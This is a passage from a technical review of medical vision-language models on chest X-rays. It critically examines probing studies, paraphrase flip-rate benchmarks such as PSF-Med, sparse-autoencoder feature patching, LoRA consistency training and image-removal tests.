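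A value of 0.42 means that the probe tended to score these sick patients lower than healthy ones. If the test used all 432 negatives, the margin of error near 0.5 is about 0.065, so chance alone is an unlikely cause. The selection could be the cause, because patients with drains were removed from the positives but not from the negatives, and a probe that relies on drains would then rank some healthy patients higher. A fairer test would exclude patients with drains from both groups. When Kale and Bajwa subtracted the direction in the hidden state that best predicts a drain, the AUROC changed by at most 0.067, which suggests a smaller role for drains. They note that the drain-free group is small and that a model, not a radiologist, identified the drains.

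### What SIIM-ACR adds

Kale and Bajwa treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax in the dataset. On 432 positive and 432 negative images, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again answered "no" every time, even for the 144 largest pneumothoraces. Lingshu detected pneumothorax in 86.1% of the positive images and MedGemma in 47.0%. Probe scores for the two failing models rose to 0.746 and 0.716, well above chance.

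This is the best evidence that the two models carry information about pneumothorax. It doesn't settle the suppression claim, because the main text gives margin AUROCs only for ChestX-ray14. If Qwen2.5-VL's margin AUROC were also about 0.7 on SIIM-ACR, its output would contain everything the probe found and only the cut-off would be wrong. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the information didn't reach the output. Kale and Bajwa measured margins and trained probes with the same models on related data, so the missing figure should be easy to compute.

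The outlines show whether a pneumothorax is present, but they don't rule out drains as a clue. A patient can have a drain in place while some air remains. If drains are common among the positives and rare among the negatives, the probe could still be detecting drains.

The SIIM-ACR images may also not come from a second hospital. Kale and Bajwa call the dataset independent, but they do not say where its images came from or whether they compared them with ChestX-ray14. Both collections hold images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is consistent with a common origin but does not prove one. If the images do come from ChestX-ray14, the replication would address the objection about text-mined labels, but it would not test transfer, because the patients, scanners and hospital would be the same. Kale and Bajwa also appear to have trained the SIIM-ACR probes on SIIM-ACR labels, so those results do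 not show that a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

### Gains from probing, and what the labels contribute

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026), a broader study, found large differences between what models answer and what a probe can read from the models. It used SLAKE, VQA-RAD and PATH-VQA, the last of which contains questions about pathology images. The study kept each VLM fixed, took the hidden state of the last input token at every layer and trained a linear classifier to pick the right answer option. It chose which layer to use on a validation set separate from the test set.

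The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in almost every case. Averaged over the three collections, accuracy for Gemma 4B, a general-purpose model, was 57.1% from its answers and 79.5% from the probes. For Gemma 27B, the figures were 69.0% and 82.0%, so the gap between the small and large models was 12 points for answers but only 2.5 for probes. Medical training did not consistently change probe accuracy. In six of 14 pairs, probes did better on the general model than on its medical version.

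Each probe had up to 1,000 labelled examples from the same collection as the test questions, while the model answered without any, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues say their method is not zero-shot. A probe can learn about the image from these labels, but it can also learn which answer usually follows which question. To separate the two, they retrained the probes of two models with every image replaced by a black one, and again with images shuffled among the questions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

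| Model and questions | Model's own answers | Probe | Probe, black image | Probe, shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | 69.9 | 82.4 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6 | 84.1 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 69.1 |

The images raise the probes' scores by 7 to 16 points, so the hidden states contain visual information relevant to the answer. But on VQA-RAD, a probe without the image scored about as well as the model did with it. An 8-point gain over the model's own answers is therefore hard to attribute to hidden medical knowledge alone.

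The main text reports no such control for PATH-VQA, where the gains were largest and Gemma 4B's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 86.4%. In another experiment, two models were fine-tuned on each collection's full training set, so that the model as well as the probe had learned from labels. The probes kept an average lead of 5 points on SLAKE and 11 on VQA-RAD, but the lead disappeared on PATH-VQA. Much of the original gain there may therefore have come from learning patterns specific to the dataset.

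Nourbakhsh and colleagues add that a successful probe does not show that the model's answer depends on the information the probe detects. They also trained and tested each probe within a single collection, so they did not test whether a probe trained on one hospital's data works on another's.

### From decodable to used

A probe can mislead in two ways. It may have learned something other than the diagnosis, which better controls can help detect. Or it may have learned the diagnosis from a part of the hidden state that has no effect on the model's answer, which researchers can test for by changing the hidden state.

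A control task is one way to check what a probe has learned. It involves training an identical probe on labels with no medical meaning, such as a random answer assigned to each question wording. If this control probe also scores well on new images, it must be recognising the wording, and the real probe could be doing the same. Only the amount by which the real probe outperforms the control is evidence about the images.

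The other relevant studies are not medical. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used drawings of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. In a pilot, their probes reached near-perfect accuracy at some positions by detecting a colour there, regardless of whether it belonged to the shape in question. The researchers fixed this by adding drawings in which the shape was missing and requiring the probe to output "none". The equivalent for pneumothorax would be to train with many X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

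In the final test, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the direction of an arrow correctly 53.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, yet probes could recover the direction from its hidden states. For each layer, Yoshida and colleagues report probe accuracy at the position that scored highest on the test drawings. Selecting the best position this way can raise a useless probe's accuracy several points above chance, as selecting the best layer did for Kale and Bajwa.

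To test whether the model used these signals, Yoshida and colleagues overwrote the hidden states at positions where the probe did better than chance. This lowered accuracy on node shape by up to 56 points more than overwriting random positions did, but it barely changed accuracy on arrow direction. The model may still use the direction signal, because accuracy on that task was already near chance and had almost no room to fall. The same problem would arise with Qwen2.5-VL on pneumothorax, so it would be more informative to measure the margin's AUROC before and after overwriting, since AUROC can fall from 0.586 to 0.5 while every answer stays "no".

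Testing a probe on a second dataset without refitting it rules out many shortcuts, because a cue specific to the first dataset is unlikely to work on the second. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) did this with simulated videos of moving objects. Each video was paired with a version in which a wall or an early cut made the outcome impossible to know, so the right response was to abstain. The team trained a probe to tell the two versions apart on one kind of video and applied it to another kind. For Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROCs over twelve such transfers ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. They hardly changed on average when the team kept only the videos on which the model had failed to abstain. The team used the second dataset's labels to choose which of 37 layers to report, so the figures are somewhat too high.

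Pramono and colleagues then tested whether this signal can affect behaviour. They took the average difference between the hidden states for unanswerable and answerable videos in one dataset, and added it to the model's hidden state while it answered questions from another. Abstentions on answerable videos rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt permitted "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The signal's effect on the answer therefore depended on the prompt's wording. Such steering shows that a large change along a direction in the hidden state can alter the output, but it does not show how much the model relies on that direction without intervention.

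A third kind of experiment copies hidden states from one case into another. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tried this on three general-purpose VLMs, using questions about whether an object appears in a picture. In 68% to 91% of the models' errors, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer when decoded as if it were the last. Copying in the hidden state from another picture corrected almost none of the errors tested (0 of 50 for LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3). Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer in their middle layers but don't use it.

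Both parts of that conclusion are weaker than they appear. The middle layers favoured the correct answer in at least 95% of cases when the model wrongly answered "no", but in fewer than 5% when it wrongly answered "yes". A middle layer biased towards "yes" for every image would produce this pattern even if it held no information about the object.

As Zhang describes it, the copying experiment could hardly have succeeded. Suppose a picture contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang requires a second picture that has the opposite correct answer and that the model answered correctly, so it contains no dog and the model also answered "no" for it. The experiment therefore replaces one state that led to "no" with another, and counts a success only if the answer becomes "yes", so even a state that fully controlled the answer would fail. Zhang chose such pairs so that the second picture's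 answer would not simply carry over to the first, but on yes/no questions the rule also removes the effect under study.

There are smaller problems too. The upper confidence limits on the three rates, 7% to 11%, exceed Zhang's 5% threshold for an effect. The reported total for the larger search through Qwen2.5-VL's attention heads (the units that move information between positions) is 12,600 attempts, but the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800. The one exception, a single head in InternVL3, changed 16 of 50 answers in a repeat test, but random noise of the same size changed 7, so part of the head's effect may be general disruption.

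Nobody has published a test of this kind for pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa acknowledge that their probe does not show that the model uses the finding. Swapping states would be awkward in Qwen2.5-VL because it never answered "yes" about pneumothorax, so there is no state leading to "yes" to swap in. It would be more practical to steer along the probe's direction and track both the margin and the answer.

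### Repairs and the labels they need

The easiest repair is to choose a new cut-off, which leaves the model unchanged. This requires the model's logit margins and labelled patients from the new hospital, both with and without the disease. Patients with the disease are harder to find. With 50 of them and a recall of 80%, the estimate of recall is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. If 2.6% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 50 cases means labelling about 1,900 consecutive images. At the Vietnamese test set's rate of 0.6%, it means labelling more than 8,000. Searching the radiology reports for likely cases reduces the work, though it may favour obvious ones. The hospital also needs a separate set of labelled patients to test the new cut-off, because a cut-off chosen to fit one sample usually performs worse on another.

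A hospital that knows only how common the disease is can set the cut-off so that the share of "yes" answers matches that rate. In the example at the start of this section, where half the patients are sick, this puts the cut-off between −4 and −2 and makes every answer correct without any labelled images. When a model ranks patients poorly, as Qwen2.5-VL does, the same method produces the right number of "yes" answers but gives many of them to the wrong patients.

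Prior correction uses the formula for the log odds. If prevalence changes from π₁ to π₂, add

log(π₂ / (1 − π₂)) − log(π₁ / (1 − π₁))

to every margin. This requires two prevalences and no labelled images, but it assumes that the margins are true log odds at the first prevalence. A VLM used as released has no known first prevalence. Suppose one guesses 2.6% for Kale and Bajwa's test, where the true share is 50%. The correction is +3.6, which would bring Qwen2.5-VL's average margin for sick patients to −0.3 and HuatuoGPT-Vision's to +2.5. The second model's margins for healthy patients are probably not much lower, so it would switch from calling nearly everyone healthy to calling nearly everyone sick.

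Estimating the new prevalence from the model's own answers fails in the same situation. If q is the share of "yes" answers, r the recall and s the specificity, then

π₂ = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

For a model that always gives the same answer, r + s = 1 and the formula divides by zero.

A small probe can do more than a new cut-off because it can use parts of the hidden state that the margin ignores. It requires labelled images from the new hospital and access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial services. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested how many labels a probe needs on PATH-VQA. With 50 examples, the probes of three models passed 71% accuracy. Accuracy rose about 12 more points by 1,000 examples, with little improvement after 500. Those results come from pathology questions, so a chest X-ray probe might need more labels. A balanced sample of 50 X-rays requires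 25 from sick patients, and finding them would take about 1,000 consecutive X-rays at a prevalence of 2.6%.

Kale and Bajwa had 864 labelled images for their SIIM-ACR probes, which reached AUROCs of 0.716 and 0.746. These correspond to best balanced accuracies of about 0.66 and 0.68. The released version of Lingshu, which shares the probed models' design, reached 0.806 on the same images without new labels or a changed cut-off. A hospital that has collected enough labels to repair a model like Qwen2.5-VL should first use them to test a different model.

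## Rephrasing experiments on familiar and unseen datasets

Rewording a question can move the logit margin far enough to change the answer, even though the X-ray and the diagnosis stay the same. Nearly all the published evidence on how often this happens with chest X-rays comes from Sadanandan and Behzadan's group, the SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven. Their figures for the same model on the same Spanish dataset range from 13% to 82%.

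### Building PSF-Med

PSF-Med pairs questions about chest X-rays with rewordings that should have the same answer. The first version, from February 2026, had 19,748 questions about 5,534 images from MIMIC-CXR in Boston and PadChest in Spain. Sadanandan and Behzadan generated the PadChest questions from that dataset's disease labels and had GPT-4 write three to five paraphrases of each question. The paraphrases use synonyms, reorder clauses, switch between clinical and everyday language, or add a word such as "any" or "significant".

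They then filtered the paraphrases in two steps. First, they embedded both wordings with BioClinicalBERT and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Then they used a pattern-matching rule to remove pairs in which only one wording contained a phrase such as "rule out" or "absent". About 92,000 pairs remained, or 4.7 per question.

The April version added VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and a stricter filter, the language-model judge described earlier. It has 3,266 questions from Boston, 14,935 from Spain and 8,649 from Vietnam. About one in eight questions asks where a finding is, so it can't be answered yes or no. SAIL Lab (2026) used only yes/no questions for the August 2026 leaderboard: 1,539 from Boston, 8,445 from Spain and 2,807 from Vietnam. These gave 49,932 pairs in total. Clinicians audited 1,200 pairs.

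The leaderboard's pairwise flip rates for open medical models run from 6.4% for MedGemma 27B on the Boston images to 54.7% for RadFM on the Vietnamese images. Five of the six models flip 1.5 to 2.4 times as often on the Spanish images as on the Boston ones. The sixth, LLaVA-Rad, flips only 0.8% of the time on the Spanish images, but it answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. SAIL Lab marks such cells as collapsed and leaves them out of the averages.

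The higher flip rates on the Spanish set are consistent with the idea that unfamiliar images make answers less stable, but they don't prove it. The questions in the two sets also cover different findings, and the models may be less confident about the findings in the Spanish set.

### Flip rate and accuracy side by side

In the April version, unmodified MedGemma 4B has a flip rate of 13.1% on PadChest and an accuracy of 59.0%. Two fine-tuned versions of it show why flip rate and accuracy both matter. The version with LoRA adapters in all 34 layers has the lowest flip rate on the Boston images, 3.3%, but is only 40.0% accurate on PadChest. The version with adapters only in layers 15 to 19 is 82.1% accurate on PadChest.

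In their August paper on predictive entropy, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the all-layer version had an accuracy of 84.2% on 196 Boston questions, compared with 80.6% for the narrower version. On 861 PadChest questions, the order reversed, with 66.2% for the all-layer version and 91.4% for the narrower one. A hospital in Boston could not have predicted this reversal from its own accuracy figures.

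The choice of layers may not be the only reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the narrower adapter five times with different random seeds. Accuracy on the Boston data stayed between 77.6% and 87.2%, but accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%. If the all-layer figure comes from a single run, it could partly reflect an unlucky seed.

The accuracy column needs a correction. In the results file behind the August leaderboard, SAIL Lab (2026) notes that earlier scripts had set every reference answer to "yes", so the accuracy scores were only the share of "yes" answers. This probably explains why GPT-5-mini scored 5.6% on PadChest in the earlier results. With correct reference answers and a new selection of 500 hard questions, the model scores 80.4%.

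It is unclear from the note whether the error also affected the open models in the April table. If it did, 40.0% and 82.1% would be shares of "yes" answers. However, the gap between the two adapters also appears on the 861 questions, where 19% of the reference answers are "no". The narrower adapter led there by 30 points in March and by 25 in August.

### General-purpose models in August 2026

SAIL Lab also tested five general-purpose models, one of them in two settings, on the 500 hardest yes/no questions from each dataset. In the table below, flip rates are pairwise, and balanced accuracy is calculated from the accuracy and the shares of "yes" answers and "yes" labels in SAIL Lab's file. All 500 Vietnamese questions have "yes" as the reference answer, so recall can be calculated for that dataset but specificity can't.

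| Model | Boston: flips | Boston: balanced accuracy | Spain: flips | Spain: balanced accuracy | Vietnam: flips | Vietnam: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 6.8% | 0.68 | 3.1% | 0.68 | 8.0% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 0.67 | 2.4% | 0.76 | 5.1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3% | 0.60 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 10.6% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9% | 0.61 | 7.6% | 0.68 | 13.5% | 33% |
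| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.9% | 0.67 | 3.8% | 0.85 | 17.7% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2% | 0.55 | 11.8% | 0.86 | 16.2% | 30% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest flip rate and the worst balanced accuracy on the Boston images, because it answered "yes" to 89% of the questions. On the Spanish images it has the highest flip rate and the best balanced accuracy. Ranking the models by flip rate alone would therefore misplace it on both datasets.

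On the data from Vietnam, the flip rate mostly follows how often a model answers "yes". GPT-5-mini found 4% of the findings and flipped least, while GPT-5.6 Sol found 36% and flipped most. GPT-5-mini's 5.1% flip rate doesn't show that it is reliable, because it rarely answered "yes".

When SAIL Lab sent GPT-5-mini the same questions again without rewording them, 7.5% of its answers changed on the Boston dataset, 2.0% on the Spanish dataset and 3.0% on the Vietnamese dataset. Random variation between runs could therefore explain its 2.4% flip rate on the Spanish dataset when questions were rephrased. SAIL Lab ran this check only for GPT-5-mini, so the other models' flip rates also include an unknown amount of random variation.

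Many of the questions also share the same wording. The 500 Spanish questions use only 47 different texts, and the 500 Vietnamese questions use only 11. A model that is sensitive to one paraphrase of a common text can flip its answers for dozens of patients at once, so the Vietnamese flip rates depend on a handful of sentences.

### Five flip rates for one model

Sadanandan and Behzadan have published five flip rates for unmodified MedGemma 4B on PadChest.

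| Flip rate | Where published | What counts as a flip | Questions | Paraphrase filter | Image conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1% | *PSF-Med*, April 2026 | Any-flip in the text, "per-paraphrase" in the table | 14,935 in the benchmark | Language-model judge | Not described |
| 13.6% | *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* | The margin changes sign between two wordings | 250, half of them positive | Not described | Not described |
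| 42.4% | *PSF-Med*, February 2026 | Any-flip, 4.7 paraphrases on average | 14,750 in the benchmark | Embedding similarity and phrase rule | Not described |
| 74% | *Predictive Entropy*, August 2026 | Any-flip, about 5 paraphrases | 861, 81% positive in the March paper | Keeps questions such as "Can you rule out X?" | Percentile window |
| 81.7% | *Consistent but Dangerous*, March 2026 | Any-flip, 5 paraphrases | The same 861 | Apparently the same paraphrases | Not described |

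The 13.1% is almost certainly a pairwise rate, as its table is labelled that way. The August leaderboard gives MedGemma 4B a pairwise rate of 13.4% on a revised set of Spanish questions. The February version of PSF-Med reports an any-flip rate of 15.6% and a pairwise rate of 4.8% for MedGemma 4B on the Boston images. If the ratio between the two rates were the same for the Spanish data, an any-flip rate of 42.4% would correspond to a pairwise rate of 13.0%. The change of definition could therefore account for the whole fall from 42.4% to 13.1%, although the filter also changed.

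In February's Boston results, the any-flip rate also rose with the number of paraphrases, from 12.4% for questions with three to 15.1% for those with four and 18.2% for those with five. If each paraphrase had an independent 4.8% chance of flipping the answer, the rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%, so the flips cluster somewhat on the same questions.

The two highest rates come from the 861 questions that Sadanandan and Behzadan call a "flip bank". The name suggests that they chose questions on which models tend to flip, which would make the rate far higher than in a random sample, but neither paper explains the selection. They also read the answer from the "yes" and "no" scores, so there are no hedged replies to exclude. The difference between 81.7% and 74% probably comes from converting 16-bit images.

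Sadanandan and Behzadan do not specify whether the 13.6% for PadChest is a question-level or a pair-level rate, although they define both in that paper. The two rates would be equal if each question had only one paraphrase.

Other models' results vary even more. LLaVA-Rad's Spanish flip rate was 58.2% in the February version of PSF-Med, 1.5% in the March paper and 0.8% on the August leaderboard. The model answered "yes" to nearly every question when it produced the low rates. Counting flips differently could not turn an any-flip rate of 1.5% into 58.2% on the same answers, so the model must have behaved differently in the February and March tests.

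### Training a model to answer consistently

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried to reduce flips by fine-tuning MedGemma 4B. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take an X-ray, a question, one paraphrase and the correct answer.
2. Run the model on both wordings and keep only the scores for "yes" and "no".
3. Turn each pair of scores into a probability of "yes", p for the question and p′ for the paraphrase.
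4. Compute a consistency loss, which is zero when p and p′ are equal.
5. Add an accuracy loss, which is small when both wordings give the correct answer a high probability.
6. Adjust the adapter's weights to reduce the sum, leaving the original model fixed.

The consistency loss is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For yes/no answers it simplifies to

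consistency loss = ½ (p − p′)(m − m′),

where m and m′ are the two logit margins. If the question gives p = 0.9 and the paraphrase p′ = 0.4, the margins are 2.20 and −0.41, and the loss is 0.65.

The accuracy loss is −log p(correct) − log p′(correct). Without it, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, as described earlier. With it, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for every patient has a loss of 0.02 when the finding is present and 9.2 when it is absent. On a balanced set, the model would have a lower average loss if it always answered 50%, and a lower one still if it used the X-ray.

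Sadanandan and Behzadan trained adapters in layers 15 to 19 on 500 pairs of question wordings from Boston. On 158 other Boston questions, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. The average gap between the margins of two wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. After training, the model answered "yes" to 76 questions and "no" to 82, so it had not collapsed onto one answer.

They then tested the adapted model on 250 PadChest questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer, without training it on any Spanish data. Flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. With 250 questions, the margin of error on accuracy is about six points either way, so the three-point gain could be chance. The fall in flips is better supported, but it comes from one training run, and another run could give a quite different result, as the five seeds of the later adapter show.

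The figures after training don't give whole numbers out of 250 questions, since 7.8% would be 19.5 flips and 69.4% would be 173.5 correct answers. All four Spanish percentages give whole numbers out of 500. This would happen if Sadanandan and Behzadan had averaged two runs or used two paraphrases per question, but the paper mentions neither.

The experiment also doesn't show what the consistency loss contributes, because Sadanandan and Behzadan report no adapter trained with the accuracy loss alone. The accuracy loss also reduces flips, since it teaches the model to answer both wordings correctly. The smaller gap between margins is weak evidence by itself, because halving every margin would halve the gap without removing any flips.

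The later papers use different adapters. For the August paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained an adapter on 2,000 questions with both losses, and the adapted model flipped on 13% of the 861 PadChest questions. Their March paper describes an adapter in the same layers trained on the consistency loss alone. With that adapter, the model flipped on 43.6% of the same questions, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that such training makes the model answer "yes" to everything.

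### An internal feature that changes with the wording

Sadanandan and Behzadan chose layers 15 to 19 because of an earlier finding at layer 17, which they made with a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active for a typical token. Google DeepMind had trained the autoencoder on Gemma, the general-purpose model that MedGemma is built on, and it reconstructed MedGemma's hidden states almost perfectly.

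To find features connected with flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B gave opposite answers to two very similar wordings of a question about the same Boston X-ray. For each case, they computed the features at the last token for both wordings and subtracted one set from the other. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" produced a margin of 8.75 with the feature at 0, while "Is pleural fluid present?" produced a margin of −0.625 with the feature at 268.

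A feature might change along with the answer without affecting it, so they tested the effect by patching. They ran the model on the paraphrase and subtracted the feature's change from the hidden state:

patched state = paraphrase state − (change in feature 3818) × (direction of feature 3818).

If the feature caused the whole flip, patching would return the margin to its value for the original question. In the pleural effusion case, patching raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, recovering 28% of the lost margin and restoring the "yes". Across all 158 cases, it recovered 45% of the lost margin on average and reversed 23 flips (15%). In 158 cases without a flip, patching moved the margin by only 0.03 on average.

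This is good evidence that feature 3818 influences the answer. The 45% is probably too high as an estimate for new cases, because Sadanandan and Behzadan picked the feature for its large changes on the same 158 flips. Intervening on four other features with large changes also reduced the flip rate, by at least 18% each, compared with 31% for feature 3818.

The feature's meaning is less clear. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan link it to formal clinical wording. "Is cardiomegaly present?" gives an activation of 312 and "Big heart?" gives 23. They suggest that formal wording makes the model more cautious and so more likely to answer "no". In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, they reject a simple split between formal and casual wording. They found activations of 302 to 386 for questions about whether a pneumothorax is present and zero for questions about excluding one, however formally they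 were worded.

The measurements behind the two readings conflict. In the first paper, "Does this show X?" gives an activation between 0 and 50, but in the second, "Does this show pneumothorax?" gives 296. The second reading also can't explain the 158 flips, because the filter was meant to remove pairs that matched a question about presence with one about exclusion. In the pleural effusion case, both questions are about presence, yet the feature's activation is 0 for one and 268 for the other. The second paper compared only four questions of each type on one X-ray, so the feature may respond to details of wording that neither reading accounts for.

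Switching the feature off for every question reduced flips at both sites. On the Boston images, the any-flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. On 3,812 questions from PadChest, the Spanish dataset, the any-flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The relative reduction in flips was smaller on PadChest (20%) than on the Boston images (31%). Switching off a comparable feature unrelated to flips changed almost nothing.

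Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried a method that requires no access to the model's internals. They rewrote every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", using a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms. The any-flip rate fell to 12.4% in Boston and 35.2% in Spain. These falls are surprisingly small. The model always gives the same answer to the same text and image, so two wordings that become the same sentence can't produce a flip. Every remaining flip must involve a wording that the dictionary missed or matched to the wrong finding. PadChest labels many more than 14 findings, so a larger dictionary might remove most of the flips there, though it would not make the answers more accurate.

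### Whether the paraphrases keep the question's meaning

A flip is an error only if both wordings have the same correct answer, and some published examples don't meet this condition. PSF-Med pairs "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" with a question about "a collapsed lung", and "Does this show atelectasis?" with one about "lung collapse". Pneumothorax and atelectasis are different conditions, so a patient with atelectasis and no pneumothorax might correctly get "no" to the first question and "yes" to its paraphrase. Adding "significant" to a question can also change the correct answer, because a trace of fluid is an effusion but perhaps not a significant one.

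Questions about exclusion, such as "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?", cause the most obvious problem because they should usually get the opposite answer to the original question. PSF-Med's phrase rule removes such pairs, but the bank of 861 PadChest questions still contains the 750 mentioned earlier. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that removing those 750 hardly lowers the adapted MedGemma's flip rate.

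That result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that responded to the questions' meaning would have flipped on most of the 750. The adapted model flipped on only 114 questions in total, so if the 750 are spread one to a question, it gave at least 636 of them the same answer as the original question. A clinician asking about a patient with a pneumothorax could then get "yes" to both "Is a pneumothorax present?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?", and the flip rate would count those contradictory answers as consistent.

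Even a perfect reader would not always reverse the answer when asked whether a finding can be excluded instead of whether it is present. If an X-ray shows no pneumothorax but its quality is too poor to exclude a small one, "no" is the right answer to both questions. Exclusion questions are therefore better scored against their own reference answers than against the reversed answer to the original question.

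Paraphrases that PSF-Med labels as "negation patterns" are another weak point. The paper describes them as harmless changes of framing, such as "Is there any sign of X?", but in the February analysis 39.4% of them caused a flip, compared with 7% to 10% for the other types. They still make up 18% of the pairs after the judge's filtering. Combining the February flip rates with the April shares gives a pairwise flip rate of about 14%. Half of that comes from negation patterns, so the rate depends heavily on whether these pairs are truly equivalent. The calculation is rough because it mixes two versions.

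The equivalence checks rely mainly on language models. GPT-5-mini judged every pair on the August leaderboard, and Claude Haiku agreed with it on 91.6% to 94.4% of the pairs they both judged. If all the disputed pairs differed in meaning, MedGemma 4B's Spanish flip rate of 13.4% would guarantee an error rate of at least 2.5%, instead of 6.7%. The two language models can also make the same mistake. GPT-5-mini also has an advantage on the leaderboard because the test contains only pairs that it judged equivalent.

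The clinicians' audit of 1,200 pairs is a better check, but it covers few of the pairs used for any one result. Only 28 of the 861 PadChest questions have a paraphrase that a clinician reviewed individually.

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by changing only the text around the clinical question. They ask the model whether a named finding is present in the X-ray, using a default prompt, a shorter one that omits most of the instructions, and a third that begins by telling the model it is a radiologist. The meaning hardly changes, but three fixed prompts cover much less of the variation in how clinicians talk.

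*Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) used a stricter check for free paraphrases, in which 13 board-certified radiologists compared original radiology reports with reworded ones. Two radiologists rated each pair as equivalent, slightly different or different enough to change a clinical decision, and a third rated it independently when they disagreed. For PSF-Med, this kind of review would be most informative on the pairs where models flipped. Invalid paraphrases are probably more common there than in a random sample, and their share among the flipped pairs would show directly how many reported flips are real contradictions.

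## Image removal, replacement and occlusion experiments

To test whether an answer depends on the patient's own X-ray (image reliance), a researcher has to keep the question the same and remove the X-ray, replace it or hide part of it. Rewording tests can't measure this because they change the question and keep the X-ray. The easiest image experiment to run is a text-only baseline, which is the model's answer to the same question without the image.

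In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan used 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present in a Boston X-ray. They replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image, and then with a randomly chosen patient's X-ray. CheXagent is a vision-language model built for chest X-rays.

| Model | Flips when reworded | Same answer with a grey image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
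| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The larger MedGemma flips half as often as the smaller one but keeps its answer more often when the X-ray is removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that some of the larger model's consistency comes from the text of the question.

That may be right, but a perfect model could produce similar figures. Suppose 11% of patients have the finding in question and the model answers "no" to a grey image. A perfect model would keep 89% of its answers with the grey image, and swapping in a random patient's X-ray would change 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 19.6% of them. Without the share of "yes" labels or the accuracy on these questions, we can't tell from the table whether the model ignores the X-ray or correctly answers "no" for most patients.

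The trade-off between consistency and image reliance doesn't always hold either. CheXagent flips more than MedGemma 4B and also keeps more of its answers with a grey image. On the more strictly filtered paraphrases of the April version, the order of the two MedGemma models reverses on the Boston images, with flip rates of 6.7% for the 4B model and 10.6% for the 27B. When Sadanandan and Behzadan switched off feature 3818 in the 4B model, flips fell while image reliance rose slightly. Agreement with the grey-image answer fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and changes in answers after a random image swap rose from 30.8% to 32.4%.

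### Four classes of answer

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, March 2026) combines the two tests for each question, checking whether every paraphrase gets the same answer as the original and whether the answer changes when the image is removed.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase flips the answer | Ideal | Dangerous |
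| At least one paraphrase flips it | Fragile | Worst |

The experiments used three versions of MedGemma 4B (as released, with LoRA adapters in layers 15 to 19, and with adapters in all 34 layers) and two of LLaVA-Rad (as released and with LoRA). The Boston test has 98 questions, about half with "yes" as the right answer. The PadChest test has 861 questions, 81% of them labeled "yes". LLaVA-Rad gave usable results on 78 of the Boston questions and 732 of the PadChest questions.

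| Model and dataset | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, Boston | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma 4B, PadChest | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| Adapters in layers 15–19, Boston | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| Adapters in layers 15–19, PadChest | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| Adapters in all layers, Boston | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
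| Adapters in all layers, PadChest | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, Boston | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad with LoRA, Boston | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
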